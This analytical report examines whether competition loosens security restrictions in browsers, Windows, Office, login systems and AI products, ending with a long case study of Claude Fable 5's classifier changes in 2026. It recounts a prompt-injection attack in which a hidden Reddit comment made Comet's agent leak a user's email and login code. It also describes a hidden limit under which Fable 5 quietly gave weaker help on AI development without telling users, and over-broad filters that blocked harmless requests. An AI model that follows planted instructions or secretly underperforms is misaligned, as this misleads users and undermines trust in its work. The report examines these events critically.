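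However, Google had reasons both to keep third-party cookies and to block them. *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024) argues that Google hesitated at first to block them in Chrome partly because it relied on them, and changed its position once it could rely on its own first-party cookies. Blocking third-party cookies might then have hurt rival advertising companies more than Google, which can observe people directly on its search engine and on YouTube. The CMA was concerned that the original plan could weaken competition in digital advertising in this way.

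In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to design the replacements in a way that favoured its own advertising business. When Google proposed the user-choice prompt, the CMA still had competition concerns and wanted updated commitments, AdExchanger reported. The CMA released Google from the commitments in October 2025 because Google no longer planned to restrict the cookies. James Rosewell of Movement for an Open Web, the group whose complaint started the case, called the outcome "a victory for the Open Web", according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

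The regulator's scrutiny probably made blocking slower and riskier for Google, but Google had not blocked the cookies before the case began either, when Apple and Mozilla were doing so. The CMA would also have had much less reason to intervene if Chrome had belonged to a company without an advertising business. Google's position in advertising is therefore the more basic explanation, because it made Google reluctant to block the cookies and made others suspicious when it tried.

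In this case, competition between browsers pushed toward stricter limits on tracking. Chrome's main competitors were stricter, and users who disliked tracking could have switched to either of them. Too few seem to have switched to make Google change its policy, perhaps because users can't see cookies at work. This is another example of Akerlof's problem, since buyers can't observe the protection.

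### Browsers with AI agents

In 2025, several companies released browsers with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Such an agent can bypass Site Isolation by carrying information from one website to another. Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this in August 2025 on Comet, the browser of the AI search company Perplexity. When Comet's assistant was asked to summarise a Reddit page, instructions hidden in a comment caused it to find the user's email address and a one-time login code and post them as a reply. Perplexity issued a fix, but Brave found it incomplete.

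The main restrictions on these agents resemble those on other AI products. When OpenAI launched its browser, Atlas, in October 2025, its agent could not download files, run code in the browser or install extensions. On some sensitive sites, such as bank sites, it paused unless the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts. An attacker who planted text for the agent to read could then steal much less, but the agent could not do tasks such as answering email.

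Google described the safeguards for Chrome's agent that December. The agent asks before it makes a purchase, sends a message, signs in with a saved password or visits a site with banking or medical information. Chrome also limits the agent to websites related to its task. A second AI model checks each proposed action without seeing the page's text, so instructions planted there cannot reach it directly. These measures are meant to limit the damage from a successful attack as well as to detect one.

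Most of the known changes since then either improved detection or reduced what an agent could do. In December 2025, OpenAI retrained Atlas's agent on attacks that an automated attacker had discovered, which need not make the agent less useful. In 2026 it moved this work from Atlas to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's cloud browser is more limited because it does not sign in to sites, while Atlas's agent could use accounts the user had already opened. This difference between two products does not show that OpenAI tightened its restrictions overall, since it can offer users other, less limited ways to browse.

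In December 2025, the consultancy Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being. Such advice gives sellers that want business customers a reason to add restrictions, but they also have a reason to remove them, because some consumers tire of confirming each purchase.

### Whether competition eroded any of these restrictions

The table applies the four conditions for competitive erosion to each case.

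| Restriction | Was a looser rival available? | Did users leave, or did the maker fear it? | Did the maker loosen it because of a rival? | Did protection fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIT switched off | Yes | Makers worried about speed | No, it was never the default | No |
| Site Isolation | Yes, Firefox until 2021 | No evidence | No, Chrome kept it | No |
| Warnings about HTTP | Yes | No evidence | No, Chrome tightened it | No |
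| Blocking third-party cookies | No, the main rivals were stricter | No evidence | No, Google dropped a plan | No, but it did not improve as planned |
| Limits on AI agents | Possibly | Unknown | No evidence | Unknown |

None of the cases meets all four conditions. For the older browser restrictions, this is fairly strong evidence, because the public record covers years and includes the browser makers' own measurements. AI browsers are too new to support much of a conclusion, and a company could have made an agent's confirmation prompts rarer without outsiders noticing.

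Four well-known cases might also give too favourable a picture. Browser makers write at length about the protections they add, but there would be little record of a restriction that a team abandoned early because a rival was faster. JIT is the closest to such a case, and competition seems to have limited how far protection went there.

### Why browsers mostly became stricter

Browser makers may have tightened restrictions partly because they cooperate. If every browser adopts a restriction, users have no looser one to move to, which is how the two sellers in the prisoner's dilemma could both have come out ahead. Google said in 2018 that it was working with other browser makers on ways to isolate sites, and the makers are now preparing a shared type of certificate. Cooperation also helps websites, because they can adapt once to a common rule. But Chrome adopted Site Isolation more than three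 years before Firefox and turned on HTTP warnings before any other browser, so Google did not need a promise from its rivals before it acted.

Automatic updates made these changes easier to introduce. The version of Firefox that began the move to Site Isolation also began installing updates in the background on Windows, even when the browser was closed. Users get new protections this way without ever opening the settings. Updates also let Google try a restriction on a small share of users and fix what broke before releasing it to everyone. However, an update can remove a protection as easily as add one, so updates explain how quickly browsers tightened restrictions better than why they tightened them.

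The best explanation for why browsers became stricter is that most users barely noticed the restrictions. Site Isolation used some memory but removed no features, and the HTTP warnings became the default only when hardly anyone would see them. Turning off JIT, which produced an alarming benchmark score, stayed optional. The effects on users were small partly because Chrome's developers spent years reducing the memory that Site Isolation needed and persuading websites to adopt HTTPS. The case of third-party cookies shows that a small effect on users is not enough if the restriction costs the browser's owner a lot of money.

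An AI agent's restrictions are much harder to hide than a conventional browser's. Users notice each time an agent asks for approval or refuses to open a bank's website, and the bank can't make the prompt unnecessary by changing its site, as websites did with browser warnings when they adopted HTTPS. Companies that sell AI browsers will therefore find it harder to become stricter without annoying users, unless they can replace the prompts with defences that users don't see.

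## Evidence from enterprise software

An office worker annoyed by a login prompt usually can't switch products as easily as a browser user can, because the employer bought the software and an administrator chose the settings. The employer would pay for much of the damage from a breach, but it also pays for the time its staff lose logging in. If an extra login step takes each of 5,000 employees a minute a day, the employer loses about 83 hours of work daily.

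Contracts and audits can make a restriction worth the time it takes. A hospital may have to prove to its insurer that nobody can open patients' records with a password alone, so a seller that dropped the second login step could lose the hospital as a customer. But changing suppliers is slow, because it means moving years of files and retraining staff. Old systems are also hard to give up. Microsoft (2023) promised customers more secure defaults but conceded that "no enterprise has the luxury of jettisoning legacy infrastructure". So a business that dislikes a restriction will often complain before it considers leaving, and a large customer that complains may get an exception or a later deadline.

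### Administrator prompts in Windows

Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, introduced prompts called User Account Control. Until then, most programs could change anything on a computer, because most people used an administrator account. Vista gave programs only an ordinary user's rights, even in those accounts. Before a program could change the system, for instance by turning off the firewall, the screen dimmed and Windows asked the user to approve. Fathi's *User Account Control*, published in October 2008, reported Microsoft's own data on the results.

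| Measure | Early Vista | After the first major update |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

Prompts became rarer partly because developers rewrote programs that had unnecessarily required full control, and because people install less software once a computer is no longer new. But the remaining prompts probably stopped little, since users approved about nine in ten. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared.

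Windows 7 then loosened the restriction itself. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explained in January 2009 that the new default asked for approval when a program tried to change the system, but not when the user changed Windows' own settings. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists installing official updates and pairing a Bluetooth device among the tasks that no longer caused a prompt. Users could switch Vista's behaviour back on. Microsoft expected users to see 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. Windows itself had caused about 40% of Vista's prompts, so removing most of those would have been enough to achieve that reduction.

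Far more evidence points to complaints than to competition as the cause of this change. Fathi quotes users who found the prompts aggravating, and says that customers wanted fewer of them. Apple mocked the prompts in a television commercial, which Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008) mentions and Fathi alludes to. A software reseller also commented under the January announcement that one of his customers wanted to switch to Apple because of the prompts, but this is a secondhand account of a single customer. For most companies, the realistic alternative to Vista was probably to keep Windows XP, which was also a Microsoft product and had no such prompts.

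Protection fell in at least one respect. To avoid prompts, Windows 7 let some of its own components gain full control automatically, and Microsoft now says that malicious software can exploit this to take control without a prompt. But Microsoft also redesigned the prompts, and 83% of participants who tested the new designs could say why they were seeing one. Some experienced users had switched off Vista's prompts altogether, and Windows 7's less annoying default may have kept others from doing so. Nobody has measured whether these gains made up for the lost protection.

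Microsoft has since built a stricter replacement, which it describes in *Administrator protection*. No component gains full control automatically, and the user has to confirm each administrative task with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Microsoft included the mode in an update in October 2025, then withdrew it and promised to release it later. It advises against using the mode on computers that run certain developer tools. Compatibility with existing programs is a serious obstacle whether or not a competitor's product is less restrictive.

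### Macros in Office files

A macro is a small program stored in a document, for example to fill in a monthly sales report. Attackers used to email documents whose macros installed malicious software, and the recipient only had to click "Enable content" on a yellow bar to run them. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet. The new warning has no such button, so a user who trusts a file has to open its properties and tick a box.

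The block reached a preview version of Office on April 12, 2022. In early July an administrator noticed that the new warning had disappeared and asked why. Microsoft confirmed that it had temporarily withdrawn the block "following user feedback" to make it easier to use, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Confirms Temporary Rollback of Macro Blocking Feature*. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reports that some clients had complained, and that security experts criticised the withdrawal. TechSpot's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns* reports that one of these experts, Shane Huntley of Google's Threat Analysis Group, called it a "sad decision".

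Microsoft resumed the rollout of its default block on macros from the internet on July 27, 2022. *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* shows that businesses on the slowest update schedule received it on January 10, 2023. Administrators could still block macros themselves during the pause, so the pause mattered most to organisations that had never set a policy.

The complaints had an effect even though the customers who made them could not easily switch to another product. A company that depends on macros would have to rewrite them. Such a withdrawal could easily be mistaken for the result of competition, since the seller gives way to its customers in both cases.

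Attackers' use of macros fell steeply, but much of the fall came before most users had the block. Proofpoint, an email security company, reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that macro use fell about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. It thinks attackers were responding to Microsoft's announcements, which also covered an older type of Excel macro. In early 2023 macros "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros*. IBM, using different data, measured a 93% drop over a year in spam carrying documents with the main type of macro.

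Attacks didn't necessarily fall by 93%, because attackers switched to other kinds of file. Proofpoint saw campaigns using compressed files and Windows shortcuts rise by 175% while macros declined, and attackers later turned to PDFs and web page attachments. If 1,000 emails with macros used to infect ten computers, and 1,000 emails with the new kinds of file infect six, the block prevents four infections per 1,000 emails rather than ten.

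Attackers still use Word files to deliver links. Barracuda's *The rising threat of email attachments* (2025) reports that 83% of malicious Microsoft documents contained QR codes leading to fake websites. In June 2026, Word documents carried 40% of the QR code attacks that Microsoft detected, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). A phone that scans the code opens the fake site without running a macro, so Office's restriction on macros doesn't apply.

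### Two-factor login for businesses

Businesses were as slow as consumers to turn on two-factor login voluntarily. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) reported that, even by the most optimistic measure, only about 9% of users in organisations that relied on Microsoft's login service ever encountered it. Weinert, who ran identity security at Microsoft, also wrote that two-factor login could stop more than 99.9% of account break-ins. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2022) reported that only 22% of the service's customers had strong login protection in December 2021. The two figures don't show how much use had grown, because the 9% is a share of individual users and the 22% is a share of organisations.

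Microsoft responded by turning on "security defaults" for new customers from October 2019. These settings require everyone to register for two-factor login, and they block older login methods that can't support it. By January 2020 they covered more than 65,000 organisations, including about 5,000 that had opted in. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use more flexible controls. Microsoft says on an undated marketing page that 94% of 20 million customers on free plans have kept the defaults.

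According to *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022), the defaults protected more than 30 million organisations by May 2022, and these organisations had 80% fewer break-ins than Microsoft's customers as a whole. Part of that gap could come from differences between customers, because the defaults also cover trial accounts, and attackers may have little interest in an account that someone opened for a week and forgot. Microsoft then began switching the defaults on for older customers who had never changed their security settings. Administrators could postpone the change for 14 days or refuse it.

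Weinert also offers some evidence on whether stricter logins drive people away. Microsoft had already required its consumer account holders to register a second factor, and between 2014 and 2019 the share of accounts it retained rose by more than 10%. The share of people who could recover a lost password without help rose from under 20% to over 90% in the same period. Registering a phone number probably helped with both, and easier recovery may have made up for the annoyance. Other changes over those five years could also have affected retention, but a mass departure would likely have shown in the figures.

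### Snowflake after the 2024 thefts

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies, and until 2024 it let them decide whether to use two-factor login. That year a criminal group used stolen passwords, some dating from 2020, to log in to customers' accounts that had no two-factor login, and took large amounts of data. Snowflake and the security company Mandiant notified about 165 customers who might have been exposed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The thieves had not broken into Snowflake's own systems, but in June the company said it was developing a plan to require two-factor login, CyberScoop reported in *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*.

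Multi-factor authentication became the default for new Snowflake accounts in October 2024, and Snowflake announced that it would end password-only login for everyone by November 2025. The company presented this as part of a voluntary security pledge to the US government's cybersecurity agency. It later exempted people who signed in through outside analysis tools until March 2026 (Snowflake 2025), and in 2025 it temporarily withdrew one of the mandatory steps. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* says that in October 2025 the company moved the final deadline from August to October 2026, after customers said the original stages were too complex. The new deadline was eleven months later than the one first announced.

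Most of the extra time went to automated connections and outside tools. People who used Snowflake's own web interface had to adopt the second factor by January 2026. An automated program can't type a code from a phone, so its owner has to replace the password with a cryptographic key or the program stops working. Keboola's *Action Required* warned users of the company's data service, which runs on Snowflake, that their jobs would start failing if they hadn't switched by dates in September 2026, and that there was "no exception to request".

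Snowflake's customers asked both for stricter login rules and for more time to comply. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* says that password-only login no longer meets the standard "many of our customers demand". Within one customer, the security department can insist on a restriction while analysts ask for another six months to fix their reports. Switching suppliers would not necessarily have helped the analysts, because other business suppliers were becoming stricter too. ServiceNow's *MFA enforcement timeline* (2026) gives users 30 days to enrol in multifactor authentication, which administrators can extend to 90. From February 2027, Microsoft will no longer accept codes sent by text message or phone call, according to Penn State's *Changes coming to strengthen multifactor authentication protections* (2026).

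### The login weakness that ProPublica reported

In June 2024 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had left a known login weakness unfixed while it pursued US government cloud contracts. The weakness involved a program that customers ran on their own servers to verify employees signing in to cloud services. An attacker who took over such a server could forge the program's signature and pose as any employee, without a password or second factor.

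Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, told ProPublica that he found a security weakness in 2016 and pressed colleagues for years to act. He suggested that customers switch off the feature that let their staff reach the cloud without logging in again. By his account, managers objected that this would alert customers to the weakness, including the federal government, which was about to spend heavily on cloud computing. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020.

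Microsoft replied that protecting customers was its highest priority and that its assessment of the issue had gone through several reviews and was "aligned with the industry consensus". On technical grounds, the problem was arguably less urgent, since an attacker first had to control the customer's server. Microsoft's reply did not establish what role the contracts had played. A month before the article, Microsoft had pledged in *Security above all else* to put security ahead of all other features, citing two other attacks and the findings of a government review board.

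If Harris is right about the managers' motives, this is the clearest example in enterprise software of a seller putting sales ahead of protection. It also fits Akerlof's account of markets in which only the seller knows the quality. Federal buyers saw the convenience of logging in once but were unaware of the weakness, so they had no reason to ask for the safer arrangement.

### Protection that only reports

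Some restrictions have a monitoring mode, which records what the restriction would have blocked but lets it through. DMARC, a standard for detecting forged email, is an example. A company can publish a DMARC policy to ask other mail systems to reject messages that forge its address, to treat them as suspicious, or, in monitoring mode, only to send the company reports.

Starting with reports makes sense because many companies don't know every service that sends email on their behalf. If a shop switched straight to rejection, its customers might stop receiving receipts from an outside billing firm. But the reports can go unread for years, and meanwhile a report-only policy blocks no forged messages. Since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy, and a report-only policy meets that requirement.

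Counting the companies that have the protection can therefore be misleading. If 600 of 1,000 companies publish a policy and 350 of those only ask for reports, uptake appears to be 60%, but only 25% of companies ask anyone to act on forged mail. A company that never moves beyond monitoring hasn't loosened anything, and competition has little effect on that choice. The person who switches on blocking takes the blame if real messages disappear, while few people notice if it stays off.

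### AI assistants and agents at work

Sellers of AI products have tended to start organisations on stricter settings than individuals, or to loosen organisations' settings later. OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to organisations almost four months before it began extending the feature to personal accounts, and it left its "dots" agents off for Enterprise customers. Anthropic put enterprise customers last in its rollout of auto mode as the default. If these sellers had expected looser settings to win them business customers, they would have had reason to do the opposite.

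Buyers also get advice to be strict, such as Gartner's recommendation to block AI browsers. Microsoft now cites AI as a reason to tighten older products. In *Ignite’25 Spotlight*, Mani (2025) introduced a "Baseline security mode" for Microsoft's office software to protect against outdated settings and "emerging AI risks exploiting them". Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) said users' feedback was clear that Windows must be "secure by default", because apps were changing settings without users' consent. In 2008, the company had cited feedback as a reason to show fewer prompts.

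Buyers whose agents start switched off may only want time to check them, rather than permanent restrictions. Gusto, the payroll company that adopted auto mode, wanted fewer interruptions for its engineers but kept an automated check on what Claude Code did. That suggests demand for restrictions that take less of employees' time, though Anthropic chose to publish Gusto's story and probably wouldn't have published one from a customer that wanted no checks. Sellers could provide better evidence by reporting how many organisations switch on an agent within, say, six months, and how many of those then remove its approval steps.

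### Which protections needed an incident

The table compares the cases in which a seller loosened, delayed or left out a protection.

| Case | What the seller did | Sign of competition | What led to tighter protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows prompts | Removed some in Windows 7 | Apple's commercial, one customer at second hand | No single incident; the replacement was delayed in 2025 |
| Office macros | Withdrew the block for a few weeks | None | No incident; experts criticised the withdrawal, and Microsoft said it was temporary |
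| Microsoft's business login | Left the second factor optional until 2019 | None | Microsoft's own data on break-ins |
| Snowflake's login | Left it optional, then extended deadlines | None | The 2024 thefts |
| Weakness reported by ProPublica | Left it unfixed, according to Harris | Fear of losing federal contracts | No fix before the SolarWinds attack |

No case meets all four conditions for competitive erosion. Windows 7 comes closest, because a looser product existed and protection fell in one respect, but even without competition Microsoft had ample reason to remove prompts that its customers hated and usually clicked through. The fear of losing customers is better documented in the ProPublica case, but there the seller failed to add a protection rather than removing an existing one. Microsoft did lift the macro block for a few weeks, but there is no sign that a rival was involved.

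Snowflake required the second factor only after thieves had stolen data from its customers, whereas Microsoft changed its login defaults and restored the macro block without waiting for a particular disaster. One likely reason is that Microsoft could count break-ins across millions of organisations, so it could see the harm of doing nothing before any single break-in became famous. Anyone who opened a file could also see that the macro warning had gone, so an administrator noticed and outside experts could object within days. The customers endangered by the weakness Harris described could not see it, and it remained unfixed for years.

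## Claude Fable 5: how one model's restrictions changed in 2026

Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 and its successors five times between June and November 2026, tightening some and loosening others, and usually gave a reason. This makes Fable the best-documented case of an AI company changing a product's restrictions while customers could leave for rivals. But Anthropic has published much more about how often the filters were triggered than about what they missed.

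### The launch and the safety margin

Anthropic at first judged models of this class too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 it gave the first one, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected security teams and infrastructure providers, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5, released on June 9, was the first that anyone could use. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Distillation means using a model's answers to train a copy, which may lack the original's safeguards.

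Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said this might no longer be enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, the models outperformed specialised systems at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

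Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the company's deliberate over-blocking, which it calls a "safety margin". Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous requests are from 0 to 100, and everything Anthropic wants to block ought to score at least 60. If the threshold is 60, a user who finds wording that lowers a request's score by 15 points can get an answer to one that ought to score 70. If the threshold is 40, the same trick works only on requests that ought to score below 55, all of which are harmless. But the classifier then also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

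Anthropic's Dianne Penn described the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). The company expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become less frequent. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

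Fallbacks averaged under 5% of sessions at launch, but the rates were far higher in biology, as the test with 120 academic questions showed. Mike Famulare, who studies disease modelling at an institute in the Gates Foundation, was among those who complained, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The same article says that fallbacks could happen on a user's first message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, which may explain the fallbacks on first messages.

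### A hidden limit on AI development

The strongest protest was about a restriction that users could not see. Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that the model would give weaker help with some work on building advanced AI models, such as designing the systems that train them. The model would still answer, but it would not tell users that its help was limited. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations.

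Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, Fable 5 would have weakened its answers to about 30% of their requests.

Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can speed up the development of their successors. It already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that enforcing the ban through the model would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's. He thought this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the advance of AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to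 justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the limit visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limit. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so making one robust enough takes time, whereas a hidden filter can target fewer requests, with very few false positives. It therefore warned that users might see more false positives after the change, but did not say how many.

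The protest led Anthropic to make the restriction visible to users, but not to loosen it. Researchers who know that a request was blocked can reword it, use another model or complain, whereas before they might have wasted a week on a secretly weakened answer. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. The restriction remains in place for Fable 5.2, and Opus 5 now answers the flagged requests.

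### Suspension and return

On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from rivals, and found they could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because it reached only into the safety margin.

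The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Many users concluded that the model had become worse. paddo writes that the testing company BridgeBench showed within a day that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

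The hiring and testing company Mercor measured a large effect on software work. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the June version completed 65.5% of the tasks in a software engineering test, and its *Fable 5 is back* reports 54.8% for the July version. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score for building and connecting systems fell only from 61.3% to 59.3%.

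Opus 4.8 alone scored 45.3%, about 20 points below the June version of Fable 5. If it trailed by the same margin on the tasks it took over, it took over about half of all attempts ($10.7 / 20.2 \approx 0.53$). The share would be smaller if Fable 5 had an unusually large lead on those tasks, but a 10.7-point drop would still require Opus 4.8 to take over at least about a tenth of attempts. Some of the drop could be due to chance, since the June score had a margin of error of 6.2 points. Mercor also ran the June test before launch, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new classifier only if the launch filters were already on.

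### Looser filters from August to November

In August Anthropic narrowed its very broad biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules about what to block, to describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or study biology, and help clinicians with more of their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so the model remained unsuitable for professional research.

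Anthropic has described this 85% in two ways. In August, it said this was the drop in all biology fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the figure to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true if almost all of the old fallbacks came from such questions, or if fallbacks on riskier research fell about as much. The second case would mean a loss of protection. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use research (work with both beneficial and dangerous applications), but the announcement gives no miss rate.

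The August announcement also names Opus 5, a newer and more capable model than Opus 4.8, as the fallback for blocked biology requests. Users lose less from each of these blocks as a result, but the change in fallback doesn't affect how many requests are blocked. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, could look for weaknesses in a program's source code, the form in which programmers write it. Anthropic says it had already allowed this on Opus 5 in July, with safeguards that otherwise matched Fable 5's. Fable 5.1 still could not write exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness), scan compiled programs for weaknesses or carry out penetration tests (practice attacks on a system). Those requests went to an Opus model instead.

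Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", because of the new rule and a more precise classifier. If "previous safeguards" refers to the stricter July version, part of the reduction only reversed the July tightening. For example, if that tightening had raised interventions from 10 to 15 per 100 sessions, a 60% cut would leave 6, which is 40% below the launch level.

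Anthropic also says its new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now search for vulnerabilities. In June, it had listed finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests it meant to block. Those blocks were correct under the old rule, so this part of the improvement comes from changing what counts as a false positive.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. It blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's chatbot, Claude Code and its office assistant Cowork, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If almost all blocks were of these two kinds, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, since $0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 40 = 55$. Two successive cuts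 of 60% would leave about a sixth of the summer's cybersecurity blocks, though Anthropic measured the cuts on different sets of products.

### Rules, thresholds and classifiers

Anthropic often changed the rules, the threshold and the classifier together. The table shows what it did to each in the four changes that affected cybersecurity or biology.

| Change | Written rules | Threshold | Classifier |
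|---|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity | No change announced | Stricter in effect | Retrained |
| August, biology | Narrower | Looser | Retrained |
| September, cybersecurity | Narrower | Stricter | More precise, according to Anthropic |
| November, both | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

In July, Anthropic described its new classifier as improved. It blocked more of the requests Anthropic wanted to block, but also more harmless ones, as a stricter threshold would have done. The August change mainly narrowed the prohibition, which at launch had covered even a high-school question about giraffes. Allowing such questions barely reduced protection, but only a comparison of the miss rate for dangerous requests before and after the change could show whether any dangerous requests now get through.

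In September, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. That alone would have increased the number of blocks, so the whole decrease must have come from the narrower rule and the better classifier, in unknown proportions. Anthropic could separate the two effects by running the same harmless requests, excluding requests to find vulnerabilities, through the old and new filters. Any remaining drop in blocks would show how much the classifier had improved.

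Whether the new rule weakened protection depends on who uses it. An attacker can search public source code for weaknesses as easily as a defender can, but would still have to write the exploit without Fable 5.1's help. paddo reports that Trajectory Labs, which also tested Claude with prompt injections, sent Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests over 74 hours but could not make it write a working exploit on its own. The company did obtain four exploits by other means. This is fairly good evidence that the filter still stops the more dangerous step, writing the exploit, but it doesn't show whether the filter does so better than Fable 5's did.

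Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right and the rules did not change, the classifier must have improved to produce 55% fewer blocks. But Pogorelec gives no miss rate, and a looser threshold could also explain the drop.

### Access for vetted professionals

Anthropic now runs two main trusted access programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. When Fable 5 came out, Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filter, and Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version without the biology filter. Penn told Axios in June that there was no clear timeline for wider access.

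By September, the Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. At that stage, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The Cyber Verification Program offered security professionals looser filters on some less capable models and was due to add Mythos later. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programs, and organisations in either field could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

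The September announcement doesn't include the number of people who had applied to these programs or how long approval takes. One commenter on the forum Hacker News who claimed to be in the cybersecurity program still found Fable unusable for writing rules that detect attacks. Another said that Anthropic lifts the filters for whole organisations, not individual users. paddo, who relays both complaints, notes that they are anecdotes and not survey results.

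Enterprise customers can also benefit from Mythos without joining a program. Anthropic's Claude Security service uses it to scan their code and report weaknesses. Customers cannot give the model other tasks, so they get help with defence but no access to its most dangerous uses.

### Whether the launch filters were too broad

Anthropic's best argument is that the realistic alternative was a later release. It says a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Waiting until the August update would have left everyone without Fable 5 for 59 days, including programmers and accountants, and biologists would have been no better off.

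During the 19-day suspension in June, users had to use other models. If every session involved the same amount of work, a filter that sent 5% of sessions to Opus 4.8 would take 380 days to affect as many. The two kinds of error also differ greatly in the harm they could do. A false positive in biology usually means a less detailed answer, while Anthropic fears that a false negative could contribute to a catastrophe.

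Critics can reply that Anthropic had options besides a very broad filter and a delay. It had used narrower biology filters before, and it took less than two months to write rules that allowed ordinary medical questions. Critics can also argue from Anthropic's own analysis of the June bypass that if weaker models could do the same work, blocking it in Fable 5 prevented little harm. Anthropic's answer is that the margin exists to guard against the more dangerous requests beyond it. That makes sense only if people try to get around the filter, as they surely do with a model this capable.

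False positives can also cost customers money. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters block before the model has answered, including those its biology filter blocks. If a customer has automatic fallback switched on, Anthropic charges separately for the Opus answer. It says false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges for such blocks, but a researcher whose harmless question is wrongly blocked in one of those categories still pays.

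On balance, Anthropic's case is strong for a broad biology filter that lasted two months, because waiting would have helped almost nobody and a mistake could have been catastrophic. Its case for the hidden limit on AI development is weaker, because that limit served Anthropic's commercial interests as well as its stated safety goal, and users could not check which requests it affected.

### Why Anthropic made each change

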